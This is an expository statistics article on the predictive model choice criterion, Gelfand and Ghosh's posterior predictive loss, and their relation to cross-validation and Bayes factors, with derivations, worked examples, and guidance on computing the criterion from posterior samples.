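# Predictive model choice criteria that add predictive variance to squared error, compared with cross-validated scores

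## Predicting data from a fitted Bayesian model

Statisticians often fit several models to the same data and then must choose one for prediction. A much-used example comes from Hald's 1952 textbook of engineering statistics, which lists the heat given off by thirteen samples of cement and the percentages of four ingredients in each. A linear regression can use any subset of the four ingredients to predict the heat, so there are sixteen candidates. The regression with all four fits the thirteen recorded values at least as closely as any other, because adding variables never worsens a least-squares fit. A close fit to these values is therefore little help in deciding which regression will best predict the heat from the next batch.

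A fitted Bayesian model gives a distribution for data, which both the predictive model choice criterion (PMCC) and its main alternative, cross-validation, use to compare models. The PMCC scores each model by adding the variance of its predictions to its squared error on the observed data. Laud and Ibrahim described it in *Predictive Model Selection* in 1995 and tried it on the cement data, and Gelfand and Ghosh generalized it in 1998. Cross-validation instead scores a model on data kept out of the fit.

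### From prior to prediction

A Bayesian model consists of a probability distribution for the data, which depends on unknown parameters, and a prior distribution over those parameters. The prior expresses what the analyst assumes before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the data.

Suppose an instrument measures a fixed, unknown quantity with normally distributed errors of known variance 4. The analyst's prior for the quantity is normal with mean 8 and variance 4. The instrument gives five readings, 9, 12, 10, 14 and 10, which average 11. Precision is one divided by the variance, so the prior has precision 0.25 and the five readings together have precision 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. The posterior precision is their sum, 1.5, so the posterior variance is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The posterior mean is the average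 of 8 and 11, weighted by the prior and data precisions, which is 10.5.

The posterior predictive distribution is the distribution the fitted model gives to new data, averaged over the posterior distribution of its parameters. Lancaster University's *Week 3*, a set of course notes on Bayesian prediction, derives it for this case by writing the next reading as the unknown mean plus a new error. The two are independent and normal, so their sum is normal and their variances add. The next reading therefore has mean 10.5 and variance 0.67 + 4 = 4.67.

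The variance of 4 is noise in the data, and more readings will not reduce it. The 0.67 is uncertainty about the parameter, and it would fall to about 0.008 with five hundred readings instead of five. For any model with a finite predictive variance, the total is likewise the noise variance averaged over the posterior, plus the posterior variance of the model's predicted mean. An analyst who took 10.5 as the true value would leave out the second part and give forecasts that are too narrow.

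Few models have such simple formulas. In most applications, a computer draws several thousand parameter values, called posterior samples, from the posterior. In the example above, adding a random error of variance 4 to each sampled value of the mean would give draws from the posterior predictive distribution, and their average and variance would approximate 10.5 and 4.67.

### Replicates and new observations

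A fitted Bayesian model can predict either a replicate or a new observation. A replicate is an imagined repeat of the whole observed data set with the same covariates (the explanatory variables, here the ingredients). *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) describes it as the data that would appear if the experiment ran again tomorrow with the same model and the same unknown parameter values. For the cement data, a replicate is thirteen more samples mixed to the same thirteen recipes. A new observation could be a fourteenth sample, possibly with a recipe that nobody has tried.

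Laud and Ibrahim build their criterion on the replicate because each of its elements can be compared with a counterpart in the observed data. It seems reasonable to ask that a good model's predictions for an identical experiment lie close to what the first experiment produced. They call the replicate "an imaginary device". They do not expect anybody to repeat the experiment and have no special interest in predictions at those thirteen recipes.

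How reasonable it is to assume that new data will have the same covariate values as the sample depends on the use. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, give the example of disease counts by county, where future data will come from the same counties. In an observational study, the next subject will usually have covariate values not in the sample, and a time series forecast always concerns a time point that is not in the data. With grouped data, the analyst can predict new data from the existing groups or from a new group, and the same fitted model gives a different predictive distribution for each. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, do not see this as a problem, since the distributions correspond to different uses of the model. A model can,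 however, predict well for one kind of new data and badly for the other.

### In-sample and out-of-sample error

In-sample error is measured on the data used to fit a model, and out-of-sample error on data kept out of the fit. In-sample error is nearly always smaller, and the five readings show why. If the prior variance grows without limit, the prior has no influence and the model predicts the plain average, 11. The squared distances of the readings from 11 are 4, 1, 1, 9 and 1, which add up to 16. Five fresh readings from the same instrument would each differ from the average by their own error, with variance 4, and by the error in the average, with variance 4/5. Their expected total squared distance from the average is therefore 5 × 4.8 = 24.

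The shortfall arises because the average is already partly fitted to the errors in the readings that produced it. The reading of 14 raised the average and so moved the prediction closer to 14. This effect grows with the number of parameters. In a linear regression with n observations, p coefficients and error variance σ², least squares gives an expected total squared error of (n − p)σ² in sample and (n + p)σ² for a replicate. For the full cement regression, with thirteen samples and five coefficients including the intercept, these totals are 8σ² and 18σ², even though nothing is wrong with the model. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari note that, in general, the gap remains on average even when the family of models contains the true one and the parameters come from the prior.

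Cross-validation deals with this by repeatedly fitting the model with part of the data left out and judging its predictions of that part. The leave-one-out form omits each observation in turn. Without the 14, the other four readings average 10.25, so the error on the missing reading is 3.75 instead of 3. Doing this for all five readings gives a total squared error of 25, close to the 24 that fresh data would produce on average. The total is slightly high because each prediction uses four readings, while a prediction of fresh data would use all five.

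Leave-one-out cross-validation needs a thousand fits for a data set of a thousand observations, unless the analyst finds a shortcut or leaves out larger blocks (ten blocks is common). Vehtari and Ojanen also warn that when an analyst compares many models and keeps the one with the best cross-validated score, that score is too optimistic, because part of the model's lead over the others is luck.

### The trouble with Bayes factors

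Bayesian statistics had a formal method for choosing models long before the PMCC. It compares models by their marginal likelihoods, where a model's marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed data averaged over the prior. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor. Multiplying the Bayes factor by the ratio of the models' prior probabilities gives the odds on one model against the other given the data.

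Laud and Ibrahim objected on practical grounds that the method requires a prior probability for every model and a prior for the parameters of each. That is manageable for two models, but twenty possible predictors give more than a million regressions, and they call the task of specifying all these priors "daunting".

The more serious difficulty is the effect of vague priors, the wide ones that analysts choose when they know little about a parameter. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, considers fifty observations with known variance 1 whose average lies two standard errors from zero. The choice is between a model whose mean is exactly zero and a model whose mean is unknown, with a normal prior centred on zero and standard deviation τ. The Bayes factor in favour of the zero mean is

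√(1 + 50τ²) × exp(−2 × 50τ² / (1 + 50τ²)).

The Bayes factor is 0.83 with τ = 0.8, which favours the unknown mean, and 1.47 with τ = 1.5, which favours zero. Yet the two priors give almost the same posterior for the mean itself, with a posterior mean of 0.274 or 0.280 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.139 or 0.141. When τ is large, the exponential hardly changes and the square root grows in proportion to τ, so moving from τ = 10 to τ = 1000 multiplies the Bayes factor by a hundred but barely changes the posterior.

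Vehtari and Ojanen explain the mechanism by writing the marginal likelihood as a chain of predictions. The first observation is predicted from the prior alone, the second from the prior and the first observation, and so on. A vague prior spreads its probability thinly, so the early predictions are poor and lower the marginal likelihood, however good the later ones are. If the prior is improper, meaning that it does not integrate to one (usually a flat prior over the whole real line), neither the first prediction nor the marginal likelihood exists, although the posterior may still be sound.

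*Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* (2025) reports an exoplanet analysis in which changing the prior left the posteriors largely identical but sharply reduced the Bayes factor, to 9.89. The usual safeguard is to compute the Bayes factor over a range of priors, but *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) notes that for complex models this can require too much computation to be practical. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) adds that even when there are enough data to make the posterior insensitive to the prior, the Bayes factor can remain sensitive to it.

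Bayes factors are still a valid way to compare how well each model, including its prior, predicted the data, and an analyst who intends the prior seriously may want exactly that. Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, accept them for some problems, such as a choice among truly discrete alternatives. But they object that the marginal likelihood depends strongly on features of the prior that barely affect the posterior. Analysts tend to set those features by convention.

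### Notation and the criterion

Write y = (y₁, …, yₙ) for the observed data and z = (z₁, …, zₙ) for a replicate. For a given model, μᵢ is the mean of zᵢ under the posterior predictive distribution and vᵢ is its variance. The criterion is

PMCC = G + P, where G = Σ (yᵢ − μᵢ)² and P = Σ vᵢ.

G is the fit term and P is the variance term, which most authors call the penalty. A smaller sum G + P is better. Laud and Ibrahim call this sum L² and often report its square root, which is in the units of the data. *Model choice* (1999) describes the aim as predicting a replicate well while staying close to the observed values.

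For the five readings with the original prior, every μᵢ is 10.5 and every vᵢ is 4.67, so G is 17.25, P is 23.33 and the total is 40.58. A rival model that fixes the mean at 8 has no parameters to estimate. Its variance term is smaller, 5 × 4 = 20, but its fit term is 61, for a total of 81. The criterion therefore clearly favors the model with the unknown mean, even though estimating that mean adds 3.33 to the variance term. Both terms are computed without holding out any observation, so G is subject to the optimism described above, and P depends on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty.

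The criterion needs no prior probabilities for the models. Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha (2001), in *Criterion-Based Methods for Bayesian Model Assessment*, point out that it generally does not need proper priors for the parameters either, since the predictive means and variances can exist without them. They concede that a criterion value, unlike a probability, is not easy to interpret. In their analysis of an AIDS trial with 183 patients, a model with one covariate scored 16.82 on their version of the criterion and a model with four scored 16.30, but an analyst cannot tell from these two values alone whether the difference of 0.52 is large.

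On Lovric's fifty observations, the PMCC depends much less on the prior than the Bayes factor does. Its value for the model with the unknown mean changes by less than 0.02 between τ = 0.8 and τ = 1.5. That model beats the zero-mean model by 3.03 at τ = 0.8 and by 3.01 at τ = 1.5, and the margin approaches 3 as τ goes to infinity.

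## How the criterion is derived

### Squared distance to a replicate

Laud and Ibrahim start from the squared distance between the observed data and a replicate, added up over the observations and averaged over the posterior predictive distribution. The observed values are fixed in this average, and only the replicate varies. For a single observation, write the difference as

zᵢ − yᵢ = (zᵢ − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − yᵢ)

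and square both sides. The average of (zᵢ − μᵢ)² is the predictive variance vᵢ, by definition. The cross term 2(zᵢ − μᵢ)(μᵢ − yᵢ) averages to zero, because μᵢ is the mean of zᵢ and μᵢ − yᵢ does not vary. What remains is

E(zᵢ − yᵢ)² = vᵢ + (yᵢ − μᵢ)²,

and the sum over all observations is P + G. For the instrument reading of 14, with predictive mean 10.5 and variance 4.67, the expected squared distance is 4.67 + 12.25 = 16.92. For a reading of 10 it is only 4.92.

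The algebra requires only a finite predictive mean and variance, so the predictions need not be normal. The elements of a replicate are usually correlated because they share the same uncertain parameters, but these correlations do not affect the criterion because the distance is summed over individual observations. The criterion therefore has the same value for two models that have the same predictive means and variances but different correlations.

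In the same paper, Laud and Ibrahim proposed another criterion, M, which does depend on the correlations. It is the joint predictive density of the replicate, evaluated at the observed data and raised to the power −1/n. On the cement data, the two criteria led to the same choice.

### Prediction as a decision

Gelfand and Ghosh reached a more general formula in 1998 by treating prediction as a decision. An analyst must state one value aᵢ for each observation. The loss is the squared distance from aᵢ to the replicate, plus k times the squared distance from aᵢ to the value already observed. Since the replicate is unknown, the analyst averages the loss over the posterior predictive distribution:

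E(zᵢ − aᵢ)² + k(yᵢ − aᵢ)² = vᵢ + (μᵢ − aᵢ)² + k(yᵢ − aᵢ)².

The right-hand side uses the same split as before, with aᵢ in place of yᵢ. Its derivative with respect to aᵢ is zero when (μᵢ − aᵢ) + k(yᵢ − aᵢ) = 0, which gives

aᵢ = (μᵢ + k yᵢ) / (1 + k).

The best value is a weighted average of the predictive mean and the observation. Its squared distance from μᵢ is k²/(1 + k)² times (yᵢ − μᵢ)², and its squared distance from yᵢ is 1/(1 + k)² times (yᵢ − μᵢ)². Multiplying the distance from yᵢ by k and adding the two gives a factor of (k² + k)/(1 + k)², which simplifies to k/(k + 1). The smallest achievable loss for observation i is therefore vᵢ + k/(k + 1) × (yᵢ − μᵢ)², and the total over the data set is

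D_k = k/(k + 1) × G + P.

For the reading of 14 with k = 1, the analyst would state 12.25 and expect a loss of 4.67 + 6.125 = 10.79. The analyst computes D_k for every candidate model and picks the one with the smallest value.

### What the weight k does

When k = 0, closeness to the observed data does not matter, so the best aᵢ is the predictive mean and D_0 is the variance term alone. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, warn that this leaves no inherent safeguard against poor fit, because the criterion selects the model with the narrowest predictive distribution. Vehtari and Ojanen give the extreme case of a model whose predictions have zero variance, which would be selected however wrong those predictions were.

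The size of the danger depends on where the noise variance comes from. If the analyst fixes it in advance, P contains no information about fit. If the analyst instead estimates it from the data, using a regression with p coefficients and the usual noninformative prior, Laud and Ibrahim's predictive distribution implies that P equals the residual sum of squares times (n + p)/(n − p − 2). A badly fitting regression then has a large variance term too.

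When k = 1, the best aᵢ lies halfway between the predictive mean and the observation, and D_1 = G/2 + P. Vehtari and Ojanen report that Sinha, Chen and Ghosh recommended this value of k in 1999 because it gives the replicate and the observation equal weight in the loss. In the criterion, however, G has half the weight of P.

G and P have equal weight only in the limit of infinite k, where D_k becomes the PMCC. The best aᵢ is then the observation itself, which Vehtari and Ojanen call a "rather unconventional" prediction. Every model therefore predicts the observed data, and the models differ only in how large an error they imply for that prediction.

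Gelfand and Ghosh reported that their results were not very sensitive to k, and later authors have relied on this. *Accounting for spatially varying directional effects in spatial covariance structures* (2012) cites it as the reason for fixing k at 1. Some of this insensitivity is arithmetic. For two models A and B, the difference in D_k is

k/(k + 1) × (G_A − G_B) + (P_A − P_B).

The criterion is a straight line in k/(k + 1), so the order of two models can change at most once as k goes from zero to infinity. It changes only if one model has the smaller P and the other has the smaller G + P, as happens with the instrument readings. At k = 0, the model that fixes the mean at 8 has the better score, 20 against 23.33 for the model with the unknown mean. The order reverses at a k of about 0.08, where k/(k + 1) reaches 3.33/43.75, or 0.076, and the model with the unknown mean scores better for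 every larger k.

The multiplier also changes very little once k is large. It is 0.5 at k = 1, 0.9 at k = 9 and 0.99 at k = 99, so trying k = 10, 100 and 1000 is a weak test of sensitivity to k. When two models score about the same, their ranking can switch at any value of k, so the choice of k can decide between a smaller model and a larger one.

### Deviance loss for counts and binary data

Squared error treats a miss of one unit alike at every scale, which suits counts badly. *Unbiased Test Error Estimation in the Poisson Means Problem via Coupled Bootstrap* (2022) compares a prediction of 2 for a count of 1 with a prediction of 502 for a count of 501. The squared error is 1 both times. The Poisson deviance is about 0.307 for the small count and 0.001 for the large one, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean and a miss of one is nothing unusual around 500. The loss is

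d(y, a) = y log(y/a) − y + a,

which many authors double. Minimizing it over a set of data is the same as maximizing the Poisson likelihood.

Gelfand and Ghosh's decision problem works with any loss, although the best aᵢ may have no formula. According to *Model choice*, the 1999 conference paper by Ghosh and Gelfand, the minimization can be done explicitly for a version of the log score, and the result reads as a penalized deviance. For Poisson data the steps are short. The analyst minimizes E d(zᵢ, aᵢ) + k d(yᵢ, aᵢ). The derivative with respect to aᵢ is (1 + k) − (μᵢ + k yᵢ)/aᵢ, so the best value is (μᵢ + k yᵢ)/(1 + k), exactly as under squared error. Write h(x) = x log x, with h(0) = 0. Substituting the best aᵢ gives

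D_k = Σ [E h(zᵢ) − h(μᵢ)] + Σ [h(μᵢ) + k h(yᵢ) − (k + 1) h(aᵢ)].

The sum containing yᵢ measures fit. Each of its terms equals d(μᵢ, aᵢ) + k d(yᵢ, aᵢ), the deviance of the compromise value from the predictive mean plus k times its deviance from the observation, and is zero when μᵢ = yᵢ. The sum containing zᵢ is the penalty, which is positive because h is convex. Each of its terms is roughly vᵢ/(2μᵢ), so a Poisson count with a known mean adds about 0.5 whether that mean is 5 or 500. Under squared error, the same two counts would add 5 and 500 to the variance term, so in a data set with both small and large counts, the large ones would mostly determine which model is chosen.

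When an observed count is zero, the fit term in the deviance version grows without limit as k increases, unlike the one for squared error. The term is then μᵢ log(1 + k), so with a predictive mean of 2 it is 1.39 at k = 1, 4.80 at k = 10 and 9.23 at k = 100. This happens because the best aᵢ for that observation approaches zero as k grows, and the deviance loss for aᵢ = 0 is infinite if the replicate is positive. An analyst with zeros in the data therefore has to choose a finite k, and that choice affects how much the zeros count.

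The same steps apply to binary data, where the outcome is 0 or 1 and μᵢ is the predicted probability of a 1. Here h(x) = x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x), which is zero for any actual outcome, and each observation contributes −(k + 1) h(aᵢ). If the predicted probability was 0.8 and the event happened, then with k = 1 the best aᵢ is 0.9 and the contribution is 0.65. In the squared-error version, the predictive variance is μᵢ(1 − μᵢ), and adding it to (yᵢ − μᵢ)² gives |yᵢ − μᵢ|, so the PMCC is the sum of the absolute differences between outcomes and predicted probabilities. The deviance version also diverges for binary data as k grows, but its ranking of the models approaches the ranking by this sum.

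Ghosh and Gelfand applied their criterion to a large set of residential property transactions. *Spatiotemporal Modeling of Residential Sales Data* (1998) describes a similar problem, with 7,936 sales in 49 subdivisions of Baton Rouge, Louisiana, over ten years. The models use several layers of random effects for location and time. No model is a special case of another, so classical tests for nested models do not apply. The paper uses a posterior predictive criterion to choose among the models, and also leaves one year of sales out of the fit.

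Vehtari and Ojanen describe a 2004 variant by Chen, Dey and Ibrahim that divides each observation's squared error by its predictive variance given the parameters, then averages over the posterior. This brings squared error closer to the log score when the variances differ between observations.

### The L measure and censored data

In 2001, Ibrahim and colleagues adopted the squared-error form of D_k and called it the L measure. They write ν for k/(k + 1), so their criterion is νG + P with ν between 0 and 1. They see no theoretical justification for Laud and Ibrahim's choice of ν = 1 and use ν = 1/2 in their examples. The data may be transformed, for example by taking the logarithms of survival times.

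Their main extension is to censored data, where the analyst knows only a range for some of the values. An observation is right-censored if, for instance, a patient is still alive when the study ends, so the survival time is known only to exceed the follow-up. It is interval-censored if the event happened between two examinations. In one of their examples, 94 breast cancer patients attended clinics that looked for cosmetic changes after treatment. A patient who showed no change at week 7 but did at the next visit, in week 18, has an event time between those weeks.

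When yᵢ is known only to lie within a range, the variance term needs no change, since it does not involve the observed values. The fit term, however, needs a value of yᵢ to compare with μᵢ. Ibrahim and colleagues draw possible values from the predictive distribution, restricted to the known range, and average their squared distances from μᵢ. For the breast cancer patient, every draw would lie between 7 and 18 weeks.

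When outcomes are censored, the model supplies part of the data used to judge it. If a patient leaves a study so early that the record carries almost no information, the draws for that patient's outcome come from nearly the whole predictive distribution. Their average squared distance from μᵢ is then close to vᵢ, so the patient adds about (1 + ν)vᵢ to the criterion, however wrong the model is. With heavy censoring, the L measure therefore approaches the case k = 0, which favors the model with the narrowest predictions.

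With light censoring this matters much less. Ibrahim and colleagues simulated 200 survival times from a Weibull distribution with shape parameter 2 and right-censored a tenth of them. On the log scale with ν = 1/2, the true model scored 131.28. A Weibull model with an estimated shape scored 145.81, and an exponential model, which fixes the shape at 1, scored 394.58. The exponential model fits so poorly that most sensible criteria would reject it.

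Ibrahim and colleagues also proposed a way to judge whether a difference in scores is large. The analyst simulates data sets from the best-scoring model, using its prior, and records how much worse the rival scores on each. In the AIDS trial, the scores of the one-covariate and four-covariate models differed by 0.52. In data simulated from the four-covariate model, the gap averaged 1.73, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 3.67. For a model with three covariates, the average gap was 0.15 and the interval included zero, so they judged the fourth covariate unnecessary. The simulation requires a proper prior, so analysts who chose the criterion to avoid proper priors cannot use the simulation.

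The printed formula for the L measure in generalized linear models, such as logistic and Poisson regression, wrongly omits the average of the squared mean from the variance term. For a Poisson count with a known mean of 5, it would give a variance of 5 − 25 = −20. The general formula in the same paper, the average of zᵢ² minus μᵢ², is correct.

### Other names for the same formula

Applied papers call the formula by several other names, most often "posterior predictive loss". *Bayesian model selection for spatial capture–recapture models* writes the weight as w instead of k, notes that users usually set it very large, and calls the limit D_∞. Its data are binary, so its D_∞ is a sum of absolute differences. *Dynamic Bayesian Learning for Spatiotemporal Mechanistic Models* calls G + P the "D-score". *Comparison of WAIC and posterior predictive approaches for N-mixture models* calls it D_sel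 and prints the fit term as a sum of unsquared differences. This is probably a misprint, because positive and negative errors would cancel.

Published values are comparable only if they were computed with the same k and without the square root that Laud and Ibrahim often take. For the same model, D_1 is lower than the PMCC by G/2.

*Bayesian inference of mixed Gaussian phylogenetic models* reports simulations in which a more complex model scored about as well as a simpler one, and proposes reintroducing a weight by multiplying the variance term P by a number λ of at least 1. Dividing G + λP by λ does not change the ranking and gives G/λ + P, which is D_k with k = 1/(λ − 1). Doubling the variance term is therefore equivalent to setting k = 1. This change can help a simpler model if its variance term is smaller. But the concern raised in the paper is that a complex model may have the smaller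 variance term, in which case a larger λ favors the complex model even more.

### Why should predictions be close to data already seen?

Laud and Ibrahim justify the comparison by noting that, before the experiment, the model treats the observed data and a replicate as exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. But the criterion uses predictions made after the data are observed, when exchangeability no longer holds. By then the observed data have moved μᵢ toward their own values, while the replicate has had no effect on it.

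The loss rewards closeness to the observations by assumption, so the decision problem does not explain why an analyst should want it. Someone who trusts the model and wants to forecast a replicate should predict μᵢ. For the fourth reading, 14, setting k = 1 moves the prediction from 10.5 to 12.25, which adds 3.06 to the expected squared error on the replicate. That reading happened to be high, which is no reason to expect the fourth reading of a repeat experiment to be high too. Vehtari and Ojanen treat closeness to the observations as an "informal goal" that several authors have added to the loss. They also note that the literature on Laud and Ibrahim's criterion does not discuss how to predict with the model once it is chosen.

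A better reason for including the observed data is that P is unreliable on its own. Spiegelhalter et al. (2002) note that classical criteria, following Akaike's work in 1973, often aim to minimize expected loss on a future replicate. Those criteria estimate the loss for a replicate drawn from the process that generated the data, whereas Gelfand and Ghosh average the loss over the predictive distribution of the model being evaluated. If that model has the wrong noise variance, the expected loss will also be wrong, and only a comparison with real observations can reveal the error.

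This reason does not require anyone to forecast the old data. Suppose the analyst always states μᵢ. The expected squared error on the replicate is then vᵢ, and the squared error on the observation is (yᵢ − μᵢ)². Adding the two with equal weight gives G + P. The PMCC therefore follows from k = 1 with the forecast fixed at the predictive mean, as well as from infinite k with the forecast free to vary. The first derivation seems a much more natural way to defend it.

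Still, the observed data are a weak check on a model that was fitted to them, because the model tends to predict them better than it would predict new data. Vehtari and Ojanen accept that this optimism may be negligible when the observations greatly outnumber the effective parameters, but say that this is typically not so for rich models. Errors in the data can also distort the criterion. The reading of 14 contributes 12.25 of the 17.25 in the fit term, and Laud and Ibrahim say that their criteria are probably not robust to outliers. They advise computing the criterion with and without any suspect observations.

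Computing both terms from predictions that leave the observation out avoids using the data twice. Mitchell and Beauchamp proposed a criterion of this form in 1988, and Marriott, Spencer and Pettitt proposed it again in 2001. For the five readings with a flat prior, the ordinary criterion is 16 + 24 = 40. With each reading left out in turn, the fit term is 25, as before. Each prediction then rests on four readings and has variance 4 + 1 = 5, so the variance term is also 25 and the total is 50. Nearly all of the increase is in the fit term, which using the data twice had made too small. Piironen and Vehtari find the leave-one-out version intuitively better, but note that its proposers gave no theoretical treatment and that little is known about its properties. It still takes the predictive variance from the model being assessed, and adding that variance to squared error does not give a proper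 score even when the observation is left out.

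## Computing the criterion from posterior samples

When a model has no formulas for the predictive mean μᵢ and variance vᵢ, the analyst estimates both from the posterior samples already drawn to fit it.

### Drawing replicates

Suppose the program discards the early draws that still depend on its starting values and returns the remaining R draws of the parameters. The calculation then takes four steps.

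1. Take the first draw and simulate one value for every observation, using the parameter values in that draw and the observation's own covariates. These n values are one replicate.
2. Do the same for each of the other draws, to get R replicates.
3. For each observation, take the average of its R simulated values as μᵢ and their variance as vᵢ.
4. Add up the squared differences (yᵢ − μᵢ)² to get G, and the variances to get P. The PMCC is G + P, and D_k for any other k is k/(k + 1) × G + P.

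Each replicate needs its own parameter draw, because otherwise vᵢ leaves out the uncertainty about the parameters. It is easy to reuse one draw by mistake. The manual for the R package spBayes, *Univariate and Multivariate Spatial-Temporal Modeling* (Finley and Banerjee, 2026), has example code that simulates replicates of binomial data at 64 locations. The code passes the whole table of probabilities to R's random number generator, which uses only the first 64 entries, so every replicate uses the same parameter draw.

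In a model with random effects, one can simulate the replicates using the fitted effects or newly drawn ones, and the two choices give different values of the criterion.

The program can compute μᵢ and vᵢ without storing the replicates by keeping, for each observation, a running total of the simulated values and another of their squares. Bakar and Sahu (2015) test their R package, *spTimer*, on more than a million simulated observations. For a data set of that size and 4,000 draws, storing the replicates would take over four billion numbers, while the running totals take about two million.

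### Averaging the model's own means and variances

Simulating replicates adds random noise that the analyst can often avoid. Once the parameters are fixed at one draw, most models have a known mean mᵢ and variance sᵢ for each observation. The predictive mean μᵢ is the average of mᵢ over the draws. By the law of total variance,

vᵢ = (average of sᵢ) + (variance of mᵢ),

with both taken over the draws. This is the earlier split of the predictive variance into noise and uncertainty about the mean, and it needs no replicates.

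Ibrahim and colleagues work this out for generalized linear models, which extend regression to data such as counts and yes/no outcomes. Each observation has a parameter θᵢ that depends on its covariates and the regression coefficients, and a known function b gives its mean b′(θᵢ) and its variance b″(θᵢ). With the missing term restored to their printed formula, the criterion is

Σ [E b″(θᵢ) + E b′(θᵢ)² − (E b′(θᵢ))²] + ν Σ (E b′(θᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

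where E is the average over the posterior draws and ν is k/(k + 1). For Poisson counts, b′ and b″ both equal the expected count. If two draws put the expected count at 4 and 6, then μᵢ is 5, the average variance is 5, the variance of the two means is 1, and vᵢ is 6. For a yes/no outcome the first bracket simplifies to μᵢ(1 − μᵢ), so the program needs only the average probability.

Their formula for exponential survival times contains a similar error. If the mean survival time is exp(−ηᵢ), the average of zᵢ² for given parameters is 2 exp(−2ηᵢ), but the printed formula omits the 2. Without it, a model with a known rate would have a predictive variance of zero. When a model has no simple expression for mᵢ or sᵢ, Ibrahim and colleagues go back to simulating replicates.

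### A worked example

A small example has two observations, y = (4, 6), and four posterior draws from a normal model. Each draw gives a mean for each observation and one noise variance shared by both.

| Draw | Mean of observation 1 | Mean of observation 2 | Noise variance | Expected squared distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
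| 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The predictive means are 3 and 7, so G = (4 − 3)² + (6 − 7)² = 2. The average noise variance is 1.5. The four means for observation 1 have variance (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, as do the means for observation 2. Each observation therefore has predictive variance 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so P = 4. The PMCC is 6 and D_1 is 2/2 + 4 = 5.

These variances divide by the number of draws, 4. R's standard variance function divides by one less, which would give P = 4.33. With thousands of draws the two versions are almost identical.

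### Simulation error

The last column of the table gives a shortcut for computing the PMCC. For each draw, it adds twice the noise variance to the squared distances of the two means from the data. For draw 1 this is (2 − 4)² + (6 − 6)² + 2 × 1 = 6. The column's average is also 6, which equals the PMCC. The two are always equal when the variances are computed with divisor R, because the PMCC is the expected squared distance between a replicate and the data. With simulated replicates, the PMCC is likewise the average of their squared distances from the data.

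The PMCC is a plain average, so its simulation error is the standard deviation of the values in the column divided by the square root of R, the number of independent draws. Here the standard deviation is 0.82 and the simulation error is 0.41. Most fitting programs produce correlated draws, so the analyst should replace R with the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would give the same precision. For finite k, D_k is not a plain average, and the simplest way to check its simulation error is to compute it from several independent runs of the sampler and compare the results.

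The exact PMCC for the five instrument readings is 40.58. With 1,000 independent draws, the simulation error is 0.73 when the analyst simulates replicates and 0.20 when they average the model's means and variances. Simulating replicates would take about fourteen times as many draws to reach an error of 0.20.

The gain is smaller when the model also has to estimate the noise variance, because the draws of that variance are themselves noisy. The ozone data supplied with spTimer and related packages cover 28 sites in New York State over 62 days, or 1,736 site-days. By default spTimer runs 5,000 iterations and discards 1,000. If the remaining 4,000 draws were independent, the difference in PMCC between two ordinary regressions with few coefficients for these data would have a simulation error of about 2.6 times the noise variance with replicates, and about 1.3 times with averages. A difference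 of one noise variance would be too small to detect with either method. Halving the simulation error takes four times as many draws.

Models often differ only slightly in score. In the AIDS trial, the model with three covariates scored 16.37 and the model with four scored 16.30. By a rough calculation, 1,000 simulated replicates would leave an error of a little under 0.1 in each score, which is enough to reverse the order by chance.

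The estimates of the two terms also have small biases, which cancel in the PMCC. With independent replicates, noise in the estimated μᵢ makes G too large by P/R on average, and dividing the variances by R makes P too small by the same amount. For the five readings with 1,000 replicates, each bias is only 0.02. Simulation error is a greater problem when there are very few observations. In a normal regression with the usual noninformative prior, the simulation error of P has no finite standard deviation unless n exceeds the number of coefficients by more than 4. With fewer observations, a single extreme draw can dominate the estimate.

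For normal regressions, a formula from Laud and Ibrahim gives the PMCC without simulation and can be used to test new code. With the noninformative prior, the PMCC is the residual sum of squares times 2(n − 1)/(n − p − 2), where p is the number of coefficients. Their regression of the log vapor pressure of water on temperature has 21 observations, two coefficients and a residual sum of squares of 5.858, so the PMCC is 5.858 × 40/17 = 13.78. Its square root is 3.713, the value they report.

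More draws reduce only the simulation error, and the scores would still vary across data sets from the same process. Laud and Ibrahim measure this variation with a calibration number, the standard deviation of the best model's score over data sets simulated from that model. On the cement data, with an informative prior, the regression on ingredients 1, 2 and 4 had the lowest square-root score, 11.43, and the regression on ingredients 1 and 2 scored 11.84. The calibration number was 1.74, so they treated the gap of 0.41 as small and chose the simpler model. This comparison probably favors the simpler model too much, because two models fitted to the same data tend to score well or badly together, and the difference between their scores usually varies less than either score does. The later method of Ibrahim and colleagues simulates the difference itself.

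### Responses on different scales

Analysts often model the square root or logarithm of a skewed response such as ozone concentration. The criterion is in squared units of the modeled response, so its values for a raw-scale model and a square-root model are not comparable.

Suppose an ozone reading is 49 parts per billion and a square-root model predicts its square root to be 7 with variance 0.25. That observation adds 0.25 to the PMCC. A model of the raw values that predicts 49 with variance 42 adds 42, so it looks far worse. To compare the two models fairly, the analyst squares each replicate from the square-root model before taking means and variances. If that model's prediction is normal, its mean on the raw scale is 49.25 and its variance is 49.13. The observation now adds 49.19, so the square-root model does worse than the other model on this observation. Squaring the predictive mean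 would give 49 rather than the correct mean of 49.25.

Converting replicates from the log scale to the raw scale can fail. If a normal model of the logs has an unknown noise variance with the usual inverse-gamma prior, its predictions on the log scale follow a t distribution, and the exponential of a t-distributed variable has an infinite mean. The average of the converted replicates then does not converge, however many the analyst draws. The analyst can put an upper limit on the noise variance in the prior, or take logs of the other model's replicates, if they are all positive, and compare the models on the log scale. The two scales can rank the same models differently, because squared error on the raw scale gives most weight to errors at high concentrations, while on the log scale equal percentage errors count about equally.

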